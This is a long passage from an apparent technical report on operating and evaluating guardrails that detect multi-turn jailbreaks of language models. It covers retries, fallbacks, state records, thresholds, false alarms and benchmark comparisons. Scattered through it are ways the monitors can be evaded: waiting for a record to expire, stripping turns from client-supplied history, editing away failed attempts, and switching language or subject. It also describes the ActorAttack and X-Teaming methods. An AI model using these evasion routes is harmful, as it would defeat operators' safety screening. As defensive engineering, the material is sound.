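Retries also multiply when several layers of software make them. If a user's browser, the application and the gateway each try up to three times, one message can cause 27 checks. According to the Amazon Builders' Library, five layers with three attempts each can multiply the load on a failing database by 243. Both Amazon and Google therefore generally retry at only one layer. An operator may have retries without having written any, because AWS's software kits include them as standard, with a quota, according to its *Retry behavior* page.

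### Limiting the damage

To keep retries from adding too much load, a caller waits longer after each failure and adds a random delay so that calls that failed together aren't all retried at once. In Google's *Handling Overload*, each request gets at most three attempts, and a caller may retry only while retries make up less than 10% of its requests. The 10% limit keeps the worst-case load to about 1.1 times the original rather than three times. AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* recommends a maximum number of attempts or a maximum total time, because backlogs can keep a service down after the original fault is gone. A guardrail with a 100 ms budget rarely has time for more than one retry.

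Even one retry can distort a stateful guardrail's record. If the first attempt updated the record but its reply was lost, the retry counts the same turn again. In the earlier CUSUM example, a turn scoring 0.40 would then add 5.1 to the total instead of about 2.5. The application can prevent this by numbering the turns, so that the service ignores an update it has already made.

Passing a deadline along with the request keeps servers from working on checks that nobody is waiting for. Google describes a first server that sets a 30-second deadline and uses 7 seconds before calling a second, which has 23 left. If the second uses 4 before calling a third, the third has 19. Suppose an application allows a guardrail 100 ms, and a turn reaches the second stage of a cascade after 80 ms. If that stage needs 50 ms, it can't finish in the remaining 20 ms, so the server can report immediately that it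 has no verdict.

The requests that take longest to check could miss the deadline every time. At 5 ms per 400 tokens, rereading an uncached transcript takes more than 100 ms after the twentieth turn. A guardrail that failed open would then never screen the longest conversations, which give an attacker the most turns to work with. The service could finish these checks later at low priority. A late verdict can still be used to block the next turn of a conversation, though it would be useless for most web requests.

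A circuit breaker stops calls to the guardrail once the share of errors exceeds a limit. After a pause, it lets a few through to test whether the guardrail has recovered. This gives overloaded machines time to clear their queues and spares users a wait that would probably end in a timeout. But if the breaker trips when 10% of checks fail, the service loses every verdict during the pause instead of 10% of them. At the example service's peak, a 30-second pause leaves 30,000 turns unscreened or refused. The Amazon Builders' Library also warns that breakers are hard to test and can delay recovery. Amazon instead limits retries with a token bucket, which allows retries freely until a reserve runs out and then only at a fixed rate.

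A quota for each customer keeps one customer's surge from slowing everyone else's checks, because the service rejects requests only from customers that exceed their quotas. Google measures quotas in computing time because requests vary too much in how much they need. Checks vary in the same way when a guardrail rereads transcripts, so counting tokens is fairer than counting checks. Google lets the quotas add up to more than the total capacity, since customers rarely all need their full share at once. One abusive user can exhaust a customer's quota, after which all the customer's other users go unscreened or get refusals.

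When a service is close to its limit, it can reject some requests immediately, which engineers call load shedding. A typical trigger is a high number of requests in progress. Google assigns each request one of four levels of importance and rejects the least important first. A guardrail could drop its reviews of finished conversations first, then background checks on ordinary chats, and checks on payments last.

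An overloaded service that handles the oldest requests first often works on requests whose callers have given up. Uber's *From Static Rate Limiting to Intelligent Load Management* describes a queue that switches to the newest requests first under pressure. With such a queue, a guardrail that fails open may let the oldest turns through unscreened.

Load shedding can itself cause an outage. Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* describes a YouTube outage in which a risky load-shedding procedure failed to fix the problem and set off a cascading failure.

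When the main check misses its deadline, the service can fall back to a faster one rather than leave the turn unscreened. Llama Prompt Guard 2 takes about 4 ms per turn, and at the 60% recall it had in the Highflame test, it would catch about 45 of the 75 attacks in the ten-minute outage. The operator can make the threshold stricter during the outage, because a few minutes of extra false alarms may be better than no screening. The operator has to set that threshold by testing the fallback itself, since the same score from two classifiers can correspond to very different levels of risk.

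The fallback can also miss harmful requests contained in a single message. When Albrethsen and colleagues tested Prompt Guard on the single harmful requests in JailbreakBench, it caught only half, probably because it looks mainly for manipulative wording. A stateful service can reduce the risk by using its last record of each conversation to stop those that already looked suspicious before the outage, and using the fallback only for the other conversations.

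The fallback must run on machines that the overload doesn't affect. It also needs regular use. Google warns that rarely used software often doesn't work when needed, and suggests always keeping a few servers close to overload so that they exercise the fallback. A guardrail operator could send a small share of ordinary traffic to both the main check and the fallback and compare the results.

### When the record is wrong

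Storing DeepContext's records is a smaller problem than keeping each one correct. Each conversation's record takes about 12 KB, so a million take about 12 GB, which fits in the memory of one ordinary server. If the example service ran at its peak rate all day and kept every record for 24 hours, it would store 10.8 million records, or about 130 GB.

The service can miss an attack when two messages arrive at almost the same time. Suppose the CUSUM total is 7.0, the alarm limit is 10, and the messages should add 2.3 and 2.5, enough together to pass the limit. If both checks read the old total before either writes a new one, they compute 9.3 and 9.5, and the later write replaces the earlier one, so the total stays below the limit. The service can avoid this by checking a conversation's turns one at a time, or by accepting a new record only if the old one hasn't changed since it was read. NVIDIA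 warns of a similar problem within a single turn. If parallel checks modify the user's message, for example to mask personal data, the result can depend on which one finishes first.

Users can also edit an earlier message and continue from there. If the record still includes the turns they abandoned, it no longer matches the conversation and may cause a false alarm. If the service restores the record from before the edit, an attacker can erase each failed attempt and try again. A reasonable compromise is to restore the old record but keep a separate count of flagged attempts across all versions of the conversation. Restoring old records requires the service to save one after every turn, which takes nearly 100 KB for an eight-turn conversation.

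If a check times out at the fifth turn and the application fails open, the record may skip from the fourth turn to the sixth. A guardrail that rereads the whole transcript processes the missing turn at the next check, but one that relies on the record must detect the gap and process the missing turn before continuing.

Upgrading the classifier can make every stored record unusable. The numbers in DeepContext's record are meaningful only to the network that produced them. A retrained network of the same size would accept the old numbers without an error but could produce wrong results from them. Each record therefore needs a label with the classifier's version. The operator can keep the old version running until its conversations end or rebuild their records with the new one. Simple scores are easier to keep using after an upgrade if the scoring rules stay the same.

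### Rebuilding a missing record

Records also disappear when they expire or the store fails. The worst response to a missing record is to treat the conversation as new. Recurrent networks often start from a record of zeros, so a program that substitutes zeros after a failed lookup will run normally but lose all information from earlier turns.

In the earlier CUSUM example, the total was 7.0 after the sixth turn and 11.9 after the eighth. If the service loses the record after the sixth turn and restarts from zero, the last two turns bring the total to 4.9, which doesn't reach an alarm limit of 10. An attacker could cause the same reset by waiting for the record to expire. The service therefore has to distinguish a new conversation from one whose history it has lost. If a request contains earlier turns but has no matching record, the service should treat the risk as unknown.

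The service can then rebuild the record by rerunning the classifier on the earlier turns in order. At DeepContext's 19 ms per turn on a GPU, processing seven earlier turns one after another would take about 133 ms. On a CPU, it would take 3.3 seconds. A GPU could save time by encoding the messages together, because only the recurrent step has to process them in sequence.

One lost record is easy to rebuild, but losing the whole store at peak creates a surge. Seven-eighths of the example service's turns continue an existing conversation, and those turns have an average of four earlier turns behind them. In the first seconds after the failure, the classifier has to reprocess the earlier turns as well, which raises its load from 1,000 turns a second to 4,500. The load falls as active conversations get their records back, unless the surge causes timeouts and retries first. Google advises operators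 to plan for this kind of cold start by keeping spare capacity or letting traffic return gradually. A guardrail could first rebuild the records for agents with access to payments and use the fallback check for other conversations. Keeping a second copy of the store on different machines makes a total loss less likely.

Replay also requires a trustworthy transcript. If the user's device supplies the history, an attacker can remove the suspicious turns before the service rebuilds the record. The application's own copy is safer, but the application then has to store the text.

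Keeping conversation state puts users' privacy at risk, since they tell chatbots about their health, their work and other people. A record like DeepContext's reveals less than the transcript, but it may still show what a conversation was about, so the operator cannot assume it is anonymous. Albrethsen and colleagues suggest monitoring these records across an organisation's entire user base to find repeated probing. That could expose attackers who split a task between conversations, but it would also extend surveillance to every harmless user.

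A short retention period reduces what a data breach can expose, but an attacker can wait until the record is deleted and then continue. One option is to keep full records for a day and, after that, only a short note on conversations the guardrail has flagged. When a user deletes a conversation, the operator has to delete its record and any copies, or the guardrail will retain information about text that the user believes is gone.

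## Setting thresholds when attacks are rare

If nearly all of a guardrail's users are harmless, most of its alarms will be false, even if it never times out or loses a record. The operator controls the number of false alarms by setting the threshold. Published test scores are a poor guide for setting it because attacks make up a far larger share of tests than of live traffic.

### From a test result to live traffic

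Precision, the share of flagged items that are real attacks, depends on the recall r, the false positive rate f and the share of attacks π. Out of N conversations, πN are attacks, and the guardrail flags rπN of them. It also flags f(1 − π)N of the harmless ones. Dividing the correct flags by all flags gives

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

In the test by Albrethsen and colleagues, DeepContext's recall of 0.83 and precision of 0.86 implied about 28 false alarms among 800 harmless conversations, or a false positive rate of 3.5%. About one conversation in five was an attack in that test. If the share is one in 1,000 and the other two rates stay the same, precision is

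0.001 × 0.83 / (0.001 × 0.83 + 0.999 × 0.035) = 0.023.

The same detector now has a precision of 2.3% instead of 86%, and raises about 42 false alarms for every attack it catches.

Better recall would hardly improve precision. If DeepContext caught every attack, precision would rise only to 2.8%, whereas halving the false positive rate would raise it to 4.5%. For half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.083%, or one false flag per 1,200 harmless conversations. A threshold that strict would probably reduce recall. A test with 800 harmless conversations is too small to confirm such a low rate. Even if the detector had flagged none of them, the true rate could be as high as about 0.4%.

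Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked or abnormally behaving agents. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and no evaluation varied that share. One of the detectors they tested themselves had an AUC of 0.879, but its precision would be 7.6% if 2% of sessions were attacks and 0.4% if 0.1% were.

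Precision also depended on the kind of harmless traffic. When attacks made up 2% of traffic, the detector's precision was 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if they all resembled attacks. An operator whose users often discuss sensitive subjects should expect lower precision than one whose users mostly ask for recipes, even with the same detector and share of attacks.

### How false alarms add up over a conversation

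If a guardrail wrongly flags a share f of harmless turns and its errors are independent, it flags 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ of harmless conversations at least once within T turns.

Cunningham and colleagues report flag rates of 0.38% for Anthropic's original classifier system and 0.05% for its later production system. The table applies both rates to the example service, counting each query as one turn.

| Flag rate per turn | Flagged within 8 turns | Flagged within 50 turns | Flags per second at peak |
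|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 3.0% | 17.3% | 3.8 |
| 0.05% | 0.4% | 2.5% | 0.5 |

Anthropic took both figures from production traffic without comparing them with labelled attacks, so they cannot be used to estimate recall, but they do set an upper limit on precision. In the example service, about one attack conversation ends every eight seconds, and a flag rate of 0.05% produces four flags in that time. If each attack triggered a single flag, at most one flag in four could be correct.

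Errors within a conversation are rarely independent, because the subject and the user's style stay much the same. A guardrail that rereads the transcript also judges mostly the same text each time. Suppose 1% of harmless conversations are about computer security, and the guardrail flags 38% of their turns and no other harmless turns. The average is still 0.38% per turn, but only about 1% of eight-turn conversations contain a false alarm, instead of the 3% expected if errors were independent. The number of flags is the same, but they all fall on a small group of users, who can hardly use the service.

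*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) measured how false alarms add up for agents. Liu replayed 97 simulated attack-free tasks and ran detectors on the 339 tool results, about 3.5 per task. A task counted as blocked if a detector flagged any of its results. The last column shows the formula's prediction for tasks of average length.

| Detector | Results flagged | Tasks blocked | Predicted if independent |
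|---|---|---|---|
| Qualifire Sentinel | 0.9% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 70.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 71.4% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 31.9% | 53.6% | 73.9% |

The exact match for Qualifire Sentinel means little, because it is based on only three flagged results, each in a different task. The other three detectors flagged similar shares of results but blocked quite different shares of tasks. Variation in task length lowers all the measured figures somewhat, but it cannot explain the differences between detectors, because they were all run on the same tasks. Prompt Guard's false alarms were evidently more concentrated in particular tasks. An operator should therefore measure the rate per conversation or task directly rather than calculate it from the rate per turn.

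### Weighing missed attacks against false alarms

The right threshold depends on what each kind of error costs. Let q be the probability that a conversation is an attack, M the cost of letting an attack through and F the cost of blocking a harmless conversation. Blocking costs (1 − q)F on average and letting the conversation continue costs qM, so blocking is cheaper if

q > F / (F + M).

If a missed attack is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the operator should block any conversation with more than about a 1% probability of being an attack. A precision of 2.3% can therefore be acceptable when the possible harm is severe. But precision is an average over all flagged conversations, and those that score just above the guardrail's threshold may have less than a 1% probability of being attacks. How bad a missed attack is compared with a false alarm also depends on the kind of harm, so a guardrail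 that looks for both weapons instructions and insults needs a separate threshold for each.

A classifier's score usually differs from q, even if it lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the scores were accurate probabilities for training data in which one conversation in five was an attack, which is about the share in DeepContext's training data. The odds of an attack were 1 to 4 in that data but are 1 to 999 in the example service, so the operator has to divide the odds implied by each score by about 250. A score of 0.95, or odds of 19 to 1, then corresponds to a probability of about 7%, and the 1% limit corresponds to a score of about 0.71.

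Real scores can be much further from probabilities. DeepContext's training method gives extra weight to difficult examples, which can distort its scores even on the training mix. Measuring both error rates at several thresholds and comparing the total costs is safer. *PromptShield* (2025) gives such figures for the original Prompt Guard, a small detector from Meta that judges single inputs. The last two columns assume that one input in 1,000 is an attack.

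| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Attacks missed per 1,000 inputs | False alarms per 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22.8% | 2.9% | 0.77 | 29 |
| 0.999 | 17.0% | 1.8% | 0.83 | 18 |
| 0.99988 | 12.8% | 1.0% | 0.87 | 10 |

Even the strictest of the three thresholds produces about 80 false alarms for each attack it stops. If a missed attack does less harm than 80 false alarms, the operator would do better not to block anything based on this detector alone. If it does more harm than about 190 false alarms, the default threshold of 0.5 results in the least total harm of the three. More than a third of the false alarms at the default threshold have scores above 0.99988, so a score near 1 does not prove there was an attack.

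Many operators cannot quantify the harm from a missed attack or a false alarm. They can instead set a limit on the share of harmless conversations they are willing to disturb and choose the threshold with the highest recall within that limit.

### One threshold for the turn, another for the conversation

A limit on false alarms per turn treats users unequally, because longer conversations go through more checks. To set a limit per conversation, the operator records the highest score that each harmless conversation reaches. To allow false alarms in 0.1% of harmless conversations, the operator sets the threshold at the score that 0.1% of these maxima exceed. Using the maxima accounts for the dependence between turns without a formula.

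The service still needs a threshold for single turns to stop an openly harmful message at once. It can set that threshold high and apply a separate one to the record of the whole conversation. If each threshold flags 0.05% of harmless conversations, the two together flag at most 0.1%. Raising the conversation threshold as the conversation gets longer would keep the false alarm rate more even, but it would also give attackers a reason to prolong the conversation.

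The threshold also determines when the alarm comes. In the earlier CUSUM example, where the scores rise from 0.05 to 0.40 over eight turns, the running total passes 3 at the fourth turn, 6 at the sixth and 10 at the eighth. If the model would give a harmful reply at the seventh turn, a threshold of 10 raises the alarm one turn too late. A threshold of 3 raises it three turns before the reply, but two harmless turns that each score 0.20 would be enough to trigger it.

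DeepContext raised its first alarm after 4.24 turns on average. A lower threshold would probably have triggered that alarm earlier but produced more than 28 false alarms. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but delayed detection, and some attacks would have ended before the evidence was strong enough to trigger an alarm.

### Responses short of blocking

An operator can set several thresholds, with milder responses at the lower ones, because a mild response does less damage when the alarm is false. In the CUSUM example, the service could run a second check when the total reaches 3, suspend payments at 6 and end the conversation at 10. The attacker would lose access to payments at the sixth turn, while a harmless user whose total reached 3 would probably notice nothing.

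Logging is the mildest response. It stops no attack, but it gives reviewers something to examine and helps the operator recognise repeated attempts.

A second check can raise precision considerably because attacks are more common among flagged conversations than among all conversations. Suppose a second classifier examines everything that DeepContext flags, catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly confirms 10% of the harmless conversations. Precision then rises from 2.3% to about 18%, and recall falls from 83% to 75%. The 10% is deliberately pessimistic because conversations that one classifier misjudged are likely to be difficult for another.

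Asking the user to confirm an action works if the user is honest and the attack comes from elsewhere, such as a document containing instructions to send money. It doesn't work if the user is the attacker. Restricting tools works in both cases, but only against harmful actions, so the model could still write forbidden instructions.

Staffing limits how many conversations people can review. At peak, about 450,000 of the example service's conversations end every hour, and DeepContext would flag about 16,000 of them. Ten reviewers who take two minutes per conversation can read 300 an hour, fewer than the 450 attacks in that time. Reviewers should therefore focus on the most serious cases, appeals, and random samples used to check how well the automatic checks work.

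Albrethsen and colleagues suggest similar steps as future work. As a conversation's risk rises, the service would reduce the model's access to tools and databases or require a person's approval, without ending the session. They have not tested this, so its effect on attacks and on harmless users is unknown. Visible restrictions also show an attacker which message raised suspicion, while logging and a second check usually do not.

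### Calibrating on live traffic

A threshold chosen on curated test data can produce far more false alarms on prompts from real users. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) studied detectors that judge single prompts from a model's internal signals. Each threshold was set to flag 5% of the harmless prompts in Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. One detector, MTK, flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the main model. The threshold was too low because the curated prompts had scored lower than the real ones.

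Setting the threshold on real users' prompts brought MTK's false positive rate back to between 3.2% and 5.4%. But on Llama 2, its average recall over twelve types of attack fell from 96.5% to 57.0%, because much of the apparent recall had come from flagging too many prompts.

Average recall also hides large differences between attacks. On Llama 2, MTK caught 11.4% of one type of attack at a false positive rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%. Its scores for these attacks were so similar that almost all of them fell just below the stricter threshold. An operator who looked only at average recall would not know that a small change in the threshold could make the detector miss or catch a whole type of attack. When Tehabsim and colleagues allowed only 1% false positives, none of the detectors based on internal signals averaged more than 41.6% recall on any model.

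Public collections of real conversations are a better starting point, but they do not exactly match any particular service's traffic. Two of Anthropic's systems, both set to flag 0.1% of WildChat, flagged 0.073% and 0.038% of production queries in their first week. The lower rates benefited users, but the mismatch could instead have pushed the rates above 0.1%.

A shadow deployment avoids this problem because it uses the service's own traffic. To set a threshold that only 0.1% of conversations exceed, the operator needs a sample of about 100,000, so that roughly 100 are above it. The example service handles that many in 13 minutes at peak, but a week of traffic is more representative because traffic differs at night and on weekends.

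People then label a sample of the flagged conversations to estimate precision. Because the service has blocked nothing, they can also see how each conversation continued and how many turns the alarm came before any harmful reply. A shadow deployment cannot show how people react to being blocked. Harmless users will rephrase their questions, and attackers will look for wording that passes. The operator can observe these reactions by first enforcing the threshold on a small share of traffic.

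Recall is harder to measure because the missed attacks are among the unflagged conversations. At DeepContext's recall, about one unflagged conversation in 5,700 would be an attack, so reviewers who read 10,000 at random would find about two. They can find more by using the same weighted sampling as in the first stage of a cascade. Reviewers can also overlook a slow attack, which makes the estimated recall too high.

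The operator can also send known attacks through the live system. This quickly measures recall on familiar techniques, though not on new ones, and can reveal faults outside the classifier. Cunningham and colleagues found in testing that bugs in the surrounding software could work as jailbreaks, however good the classifier was.

### When the model or the product changes

A calibrated threshold can stop working when the traffic changes. Abbasi and colleagues hid the tool names in test sessions to imitate an agent given entirely new tools. With the threshold unchanged, one detector's false positive rate rose from 19.2% to 65.7%, and that of another, a recurrent network, rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. When they trained the recurrent network with some tool names randomly hidden, its false positive rate stayed between 5.3% and 7.0%. An operator who expects to add tools can train a detector the same way.

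Even a change of input format can raise the false positive rate. Liu tested Sheltron, a detector that takes each text with a label for its source. Sheltron flagged 4.4% of harmless results from simulated customer service tools when the label was "tool result" and 85.6% when it was "other". A developer who dropped the label during an upgrade could make the agent almost unusable without changing the detector.

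Replacing the main model has similar effects on a guardrail that judges replies, because the new model may write longer answers or refuse in different words.

The quickest fix is to move the threshold until the flag rate returns to its old level, but this can hide a loss of recall. Abbasi and colleagues tried this on sessions from a new field with new tools, and the recurrent network's recall fell to between 12.3% and 27.3%. A steady flag rate therefore doesn't show that a guardrail still works. After each change, the operator should rerun a fixed set of labelled conversations and known attacks, and label new samples of live traffic.

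Attacks change over time even when the product stays the same. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) compares a detector trained only on the first month of data with one retrained every week. At a false positive rate of 1%, the fixed detector caught 98.0% of later jailbreaks and the retrained one caught 99.8%. Retraining worked equally well with the detector's own decisions as labels, which would save most of the labelling work. But these labels cannot correct a detector that confidently classifies an attack as harmless, so some human labelling is still necessary.

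### Who gets the false alarms

A guardrail with an acceptable average false-positive rate can still make a service nearly useless to some people. If it flags 0.4% of harmless conversations overall, it might flag 20% of those from a group that makes up 1% of users and only 0.2% of everyone else's.

Security professionals are an example, because their ordinary questions contain the vocabulary of attacks. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested prompt-injection detectors on harmless security prompts from public sources. One detector had an F1 score above 0.98 on its standard test but flagged about a third of these prompts. Shire and Kim then tried every threshold for three detectors they had trained. None could keep the F1 score at 0.95 or more while flagging at most 10% of the harmless security prompts, and the lowest rates they reached were between 23% and 28%.

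The prompts were chosen to provoke false alarms, so security professionals would probably see a lower rate of them in everyday use. Still, the result shows that moving the threshold may not solve the problem. Training on more harmless examples that resembled attacks nearly eliminated false alarms on artificial prompts of the same kind, but many remained on the prompts from public sources. Operators should therefore collect such examples from their own users' conversations, with suitable privacy protection.

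Other professions can have the same problem. A simple word-based classifier in the same study flagged 25.2% of harmless legal texts. Doctors and nurses ask about overdoses, poisons and infectious agents, so they may also face the extra false alarms that Anthropic's probe raised on scientific requests. Cunningham and colleagues did not measure the false-alarm rate for medical users separately.

Speakers of less common languages may also get more false alarms, since classifiers usually have fewer examples of those languages to learn from. Text in these languages often takes more tokens, so a fixed input limit cuts off more of the conversation. Shire and Kim's benchmark is only in English and cannot be used to measure this effect. An operator can group conversations by language or subject, without identifying the users, and measure each group's false positive rate. A thousand harmless conversations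 per group are enough to distinguish a rate of 1% from 5%, but not to confirm a rate of 0.1%.

A higher threshold for an affected group reduces its false alarms, but if the group is defined by subject or language, attackers can switch to that subject or language to benefit from it. It is less risky to give the group's flagged conversations a second check instead of blocking them. For security professionals, the operator can instead verify accounts and relax the checks only for those accounts, though anyone who steals one also gets the relaxed checks.

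## How the guardrails perform in tests

A guardrail's recall and false positive rate depend on the test data, so a fair comparison runs every system on the same conversations. Many published comparisons come from a team whose own system wins, as in Highflame's test of DeepContext. *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) is one of the broadest exceptions. Several of the researchers had developed SelfDefend, one of the guardrails they tested, but it did not come first.

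### Nine guardrails against two multi-turn attacks

Wang and colleagues tested nine guardrails, in 13 configurations, against nine kinds of attack. Seven kinds use single prompts, and the other two, ActorAttack and X-Teaming, are multi-turn. ActorAttack approaches a forbidden subject through related clues, and the researchers tested every guardrail on the same 600 attempts. X-Teaming uses cooperating language models that revise the attack as they go, and the researchers ran it on 100 harmful goals.

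GPT-4o rated the main model's replies from 1 to 5. An attack counted as successful only if it got past the guardrail and the reply scored 5. The table gives success rates with Llama 3 8B as the main model.

| Guardrail | ActorAttack | X-Teaming | Average of all nine attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.7% | 91% | 23.7% |
| Prompt Guard | 22.5% | 91% | 16.3% |
| Llama Guard, prompt only | 22.0% | 91% | 22.7% |
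| Llama Guard, with reply | 22.3% | 96% | 22.5% |
| WildGuard, prompt only | 15.0% | 96% | 14.3% |
| WildGuard, with reply | 14.8% | 95% | 15.8% |
| GuardReasoner, prompt only | 14.3% | 92% | 13.5% |
| GuardReasoner, with reply | 10.7% | 95% | 14.1% |
| GradientCuff | 11.8% | 64% | 14.8% |

Wang and colleagues say the three "with reply" versions use the dialogue history, and they stress that all three let more than 10% of ActorAttack attempts succeed. But only 22.7% succeeded with no guardrail (first row). GuardReasoner prevented about half of those successes and WildGuard about a third. Llama Guard prevented almost none, since its rate differs from the unguarded rate by about two attempts in 600.

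It is also unclear how many earlier turns the guardrails received. Wang and colleagues say only that these versions use the model's input and output. If that meant just the latest exchange, the result is weak evidence about a guardrail that rereads the whole transcript.

The same three guardrails made no measurable difference against X-Teaming. It succeeded 95% or 96% of the time with them and 91% without, but with 100 goals a gap of that size can easily arise by chance. GradientCuff did better on Llama 3 but not on the second main model, Vicuna 13B, where X-Teaming succeeded 93% of the time with GradientCuff and 96% without it. GradientCuff relies on the main model's own tendency to refuse, so its signal is weaker when that model's safety training is weak.

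SmoothLLM, which randomly changes characters in a prompt, raised ActorAttack's success rate from 22.7% to 89.3%. This looks like a fault in the test, because it is hard to see why random character changes would make an attack nearly four times as successful. Wang and colleagues do not explain the result.

The test used the original versions of two Meta guardrails, Llama Guard (2023) and Prompt Guard (2024), so its rates do not apply to newer versions.

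### Delay, memory and an odd overall ranking

Wang and colleagues measured the delay and memory use that a guardrail adds. They define "extra delay" as the average response time with the guardrail minus the average without it, and they measure added memory as the increase in peak GPU memory use. They report most of these results in charts.

Guardrails always added more delay when judging replies than when judging prompts, because they had to wait for the main model to finish. Most prompt checks added almost no delay. GuardReasoner was much slower because it writes out its reasoning first. Most of the other guardrails added no more than about half a second.

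SmoothLLM used no extra memory, and Prompt Guard and GradientCuff used almost none. Guardrails built on a large language model generally needed more, and GuardReasoner needed the most. But the type of method did not reliably predict memory use. GradSafe, which analyses the main model's gradients and has no language model of its own, needed more memory than Llama Guard.

Some prompt checks had a *negative* average delay, because the main model doesn't write a reply when a guardrail blocks a prompt, and the time saved lowers the average. Suppose the example service runs a 100 ms check before the model starts, and a full reply normally takes 6.4 seconds. If the guardrail blocks 10% of prompts, the average response takes 0.9 × 6.5 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 5.86 seconds. The average delay is then −0.54 seconds, although every user who got an answer waited 100 ms longer for it. In tests on harmless prompts,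 wrongly blocking more of them therefore makes a guardrail appear faster.

To measure false positives, Wang and colleagues used 805 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. One version of SelfDefend flagged 22.1% of the second set. WildGuard flagged more than 10% of those prompts when it judged the prompt alone and less than 5% when it also had the reply, which can show that a suspicious question had a harmless answer.

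The overall ranking averages five measures, each converted to a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best result among the 13 configurations. The measures are the attack success rate, the share of attacks the guardrail let pass, delay, memory use and false positives. Prompt Guard came first with an average of 0.83. It is small and fast, but it let 99.5% of ActorAttack attempts and all X-Teaming attacks pass. GuardReasoner's prompt check came last despite having the lowest average attack success rate.

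Three of the five measures reward a guardrail for low overhead and for not disrupting users. A guardrail that allowed everything would get full marks on those three, zero for the share of attacks it let through, and about 0.39 for attack success, because some real configurations did worse than no guardrail. Its average would be about 0.68, higher than seven of the 13 real configurations. Operators are therefore better off using the separate measures and ignoring the average.

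### Single prompts and decision models

Other independent benchmarks provide even less evidence about conversations. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre built GuardBench from 40 datasets in several languages. IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports that the company's Granite Guardian models took the top places on GuardBench, with scores of 85% and 86%. In the Highflame test, a Granite Guardian model caught only 57% of multi-turn attacks. Highflame had an interest in that result and the model versions may differ, but a high score on a broad benchmark does not guarantee a high score on multi-turn attacks.

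*Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, by Artificial Analysis, compares specialist guard models on 7,232 single prompts from three collections. NVIDIA, which makes several of the models, was a partner in the project, though Artificial Analysis says it conducted the analysis independently. The overall score is the unweighted average of the F1 scores on the three collections, so the smallest (450 prompts) counts as much as the largest (5,083). One collection comes from the same institute as WildGuard, which may give that model an advantage. Artificial Analysis gave the models only the prompts, without replies, and lists multi-turn conversations and tool calls as work for future benchmarks.

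In autumn 2026, decision models began to compete with guard models. A decision model reads a text together with a set of questions and returns a probability for each possible answer. Abnormal's *Classifying Emails with Jev and the OpenAI Decisions API* explains that such models often do this in one pass without writing any tokens, so answering takes about as much computation as reading the input. TypeSafe AI opened early access to one of them, Jev, on 15 September. According to Tech Trenches' *The First AI Model That Scared Me Can’t Write a Sentence*, TypeSafe reports response times of 70 to 500 ms and charges $0.042 per million input tokens.

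At that price, checking the full transcript at every turn of the example service would cost about $270 an hour at peak, compared with $60 for a stateless check. If Jev ran alongside the main model, a 500 ms check would delay the first token by 100 ms. But TypeSafe itself warns that Jev becomes less reliable as irrelevant text accumulates and on questions that take several steps of reasoning, and slow attacks can involve both.

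*Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Geada, Misiura and Cyril, 2026) compares Jev with Red Hat's guardrails on safety performance, cost and latency. Red Hat published the comparison and has an interest in the outcome. Its *Developing LLM guardrail configs locally with NeMo Guardrails* (2026) describes a partnership with NVIDIA to develop and support the NeMo Guardrails library.

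Any such comparison also depends on how the decision model's questions are written. Tech Trenches describes one engineer's test of Jev on 130 computer commands. Splitting one vague question into several precise ones and combining the answers in ordinary code cut the same model's false positive rate from 14.5% to 1.8%.

The threshold matters just as much. Husain and Saha (2026) warn in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* that people often leave it at the default of 0.5 without checking whether that suits the task, which can greatly reduce performance.

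Abnormal, an email security company, tested 40 models on 1,985 artificial emails modelled on difficult real cases and found that the required precision can change the ranking. Larger models generally did better on a combined score, and general-purpose language models led. Abnormal then measured how many attacks each model caught at a threshold where 99% of its alarms were correct. Most models, including all 34 open decision models, caught only a small fraction. OpenAI's decision model caught most of what one of the leading language models did, and was much cheaper and faster. The test used emails rather than chats, but a guardrail that blocks users automatically must also raise few false alarms.

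### Two disagreements between studies

Prompt Guard illustrates how much a guardrail's results depend on the attacks used in the test. In the Highflame test, Prompt Guard 2 caught 60% of multi-turn attacks, second only to DeepContext and well ahead of Llama Guard 4. In the test by Wang and colleagues, the original Prompt Guard caught 0.5% of the ActorAttack attempts, fewer than Llama Guard caught when it classified prompts.

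The newer version may be better, but the attacks probably explain more of the gap. Prompt Guard looks mainly for manipulative wording. It caught all 1,000 of the jailbreak prompts that Wang and colleagues took from the internet, where such wording is common, and none of a set of harmful questions in Bengali. ActorAttack's messages sound like ordinary questions. Prompt Guard can therefore rank near the top or near the bottom, depending on how much of the test data contains manipulative wording.

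The second disagreement is about Llama Guard. In Wang and colleagues' ranking, the version that judges replies came second overall. *PsychoPass* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026), a working paper from the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore, found that the newer Llama Guard 4 did little better than guessing. Ozmen and Majumdar were testing their own detector, so their comparison is not independent.

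The test used an automated attack that escalates gradually to produce 7,525 conversations with four models. Each attack ended at the first reply that a judge model scored above 0.8, or after eight turns. All the conversations were attacks, and the task was to predict which would succeed. PsychoPass turns each message into a list of numbers and measures the path from one message to the next, such as its length and how direct it is. The table shows AUCs for 2,926 conversations that reached at least six turns.

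| Turns available | PsychoPass | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.49 |

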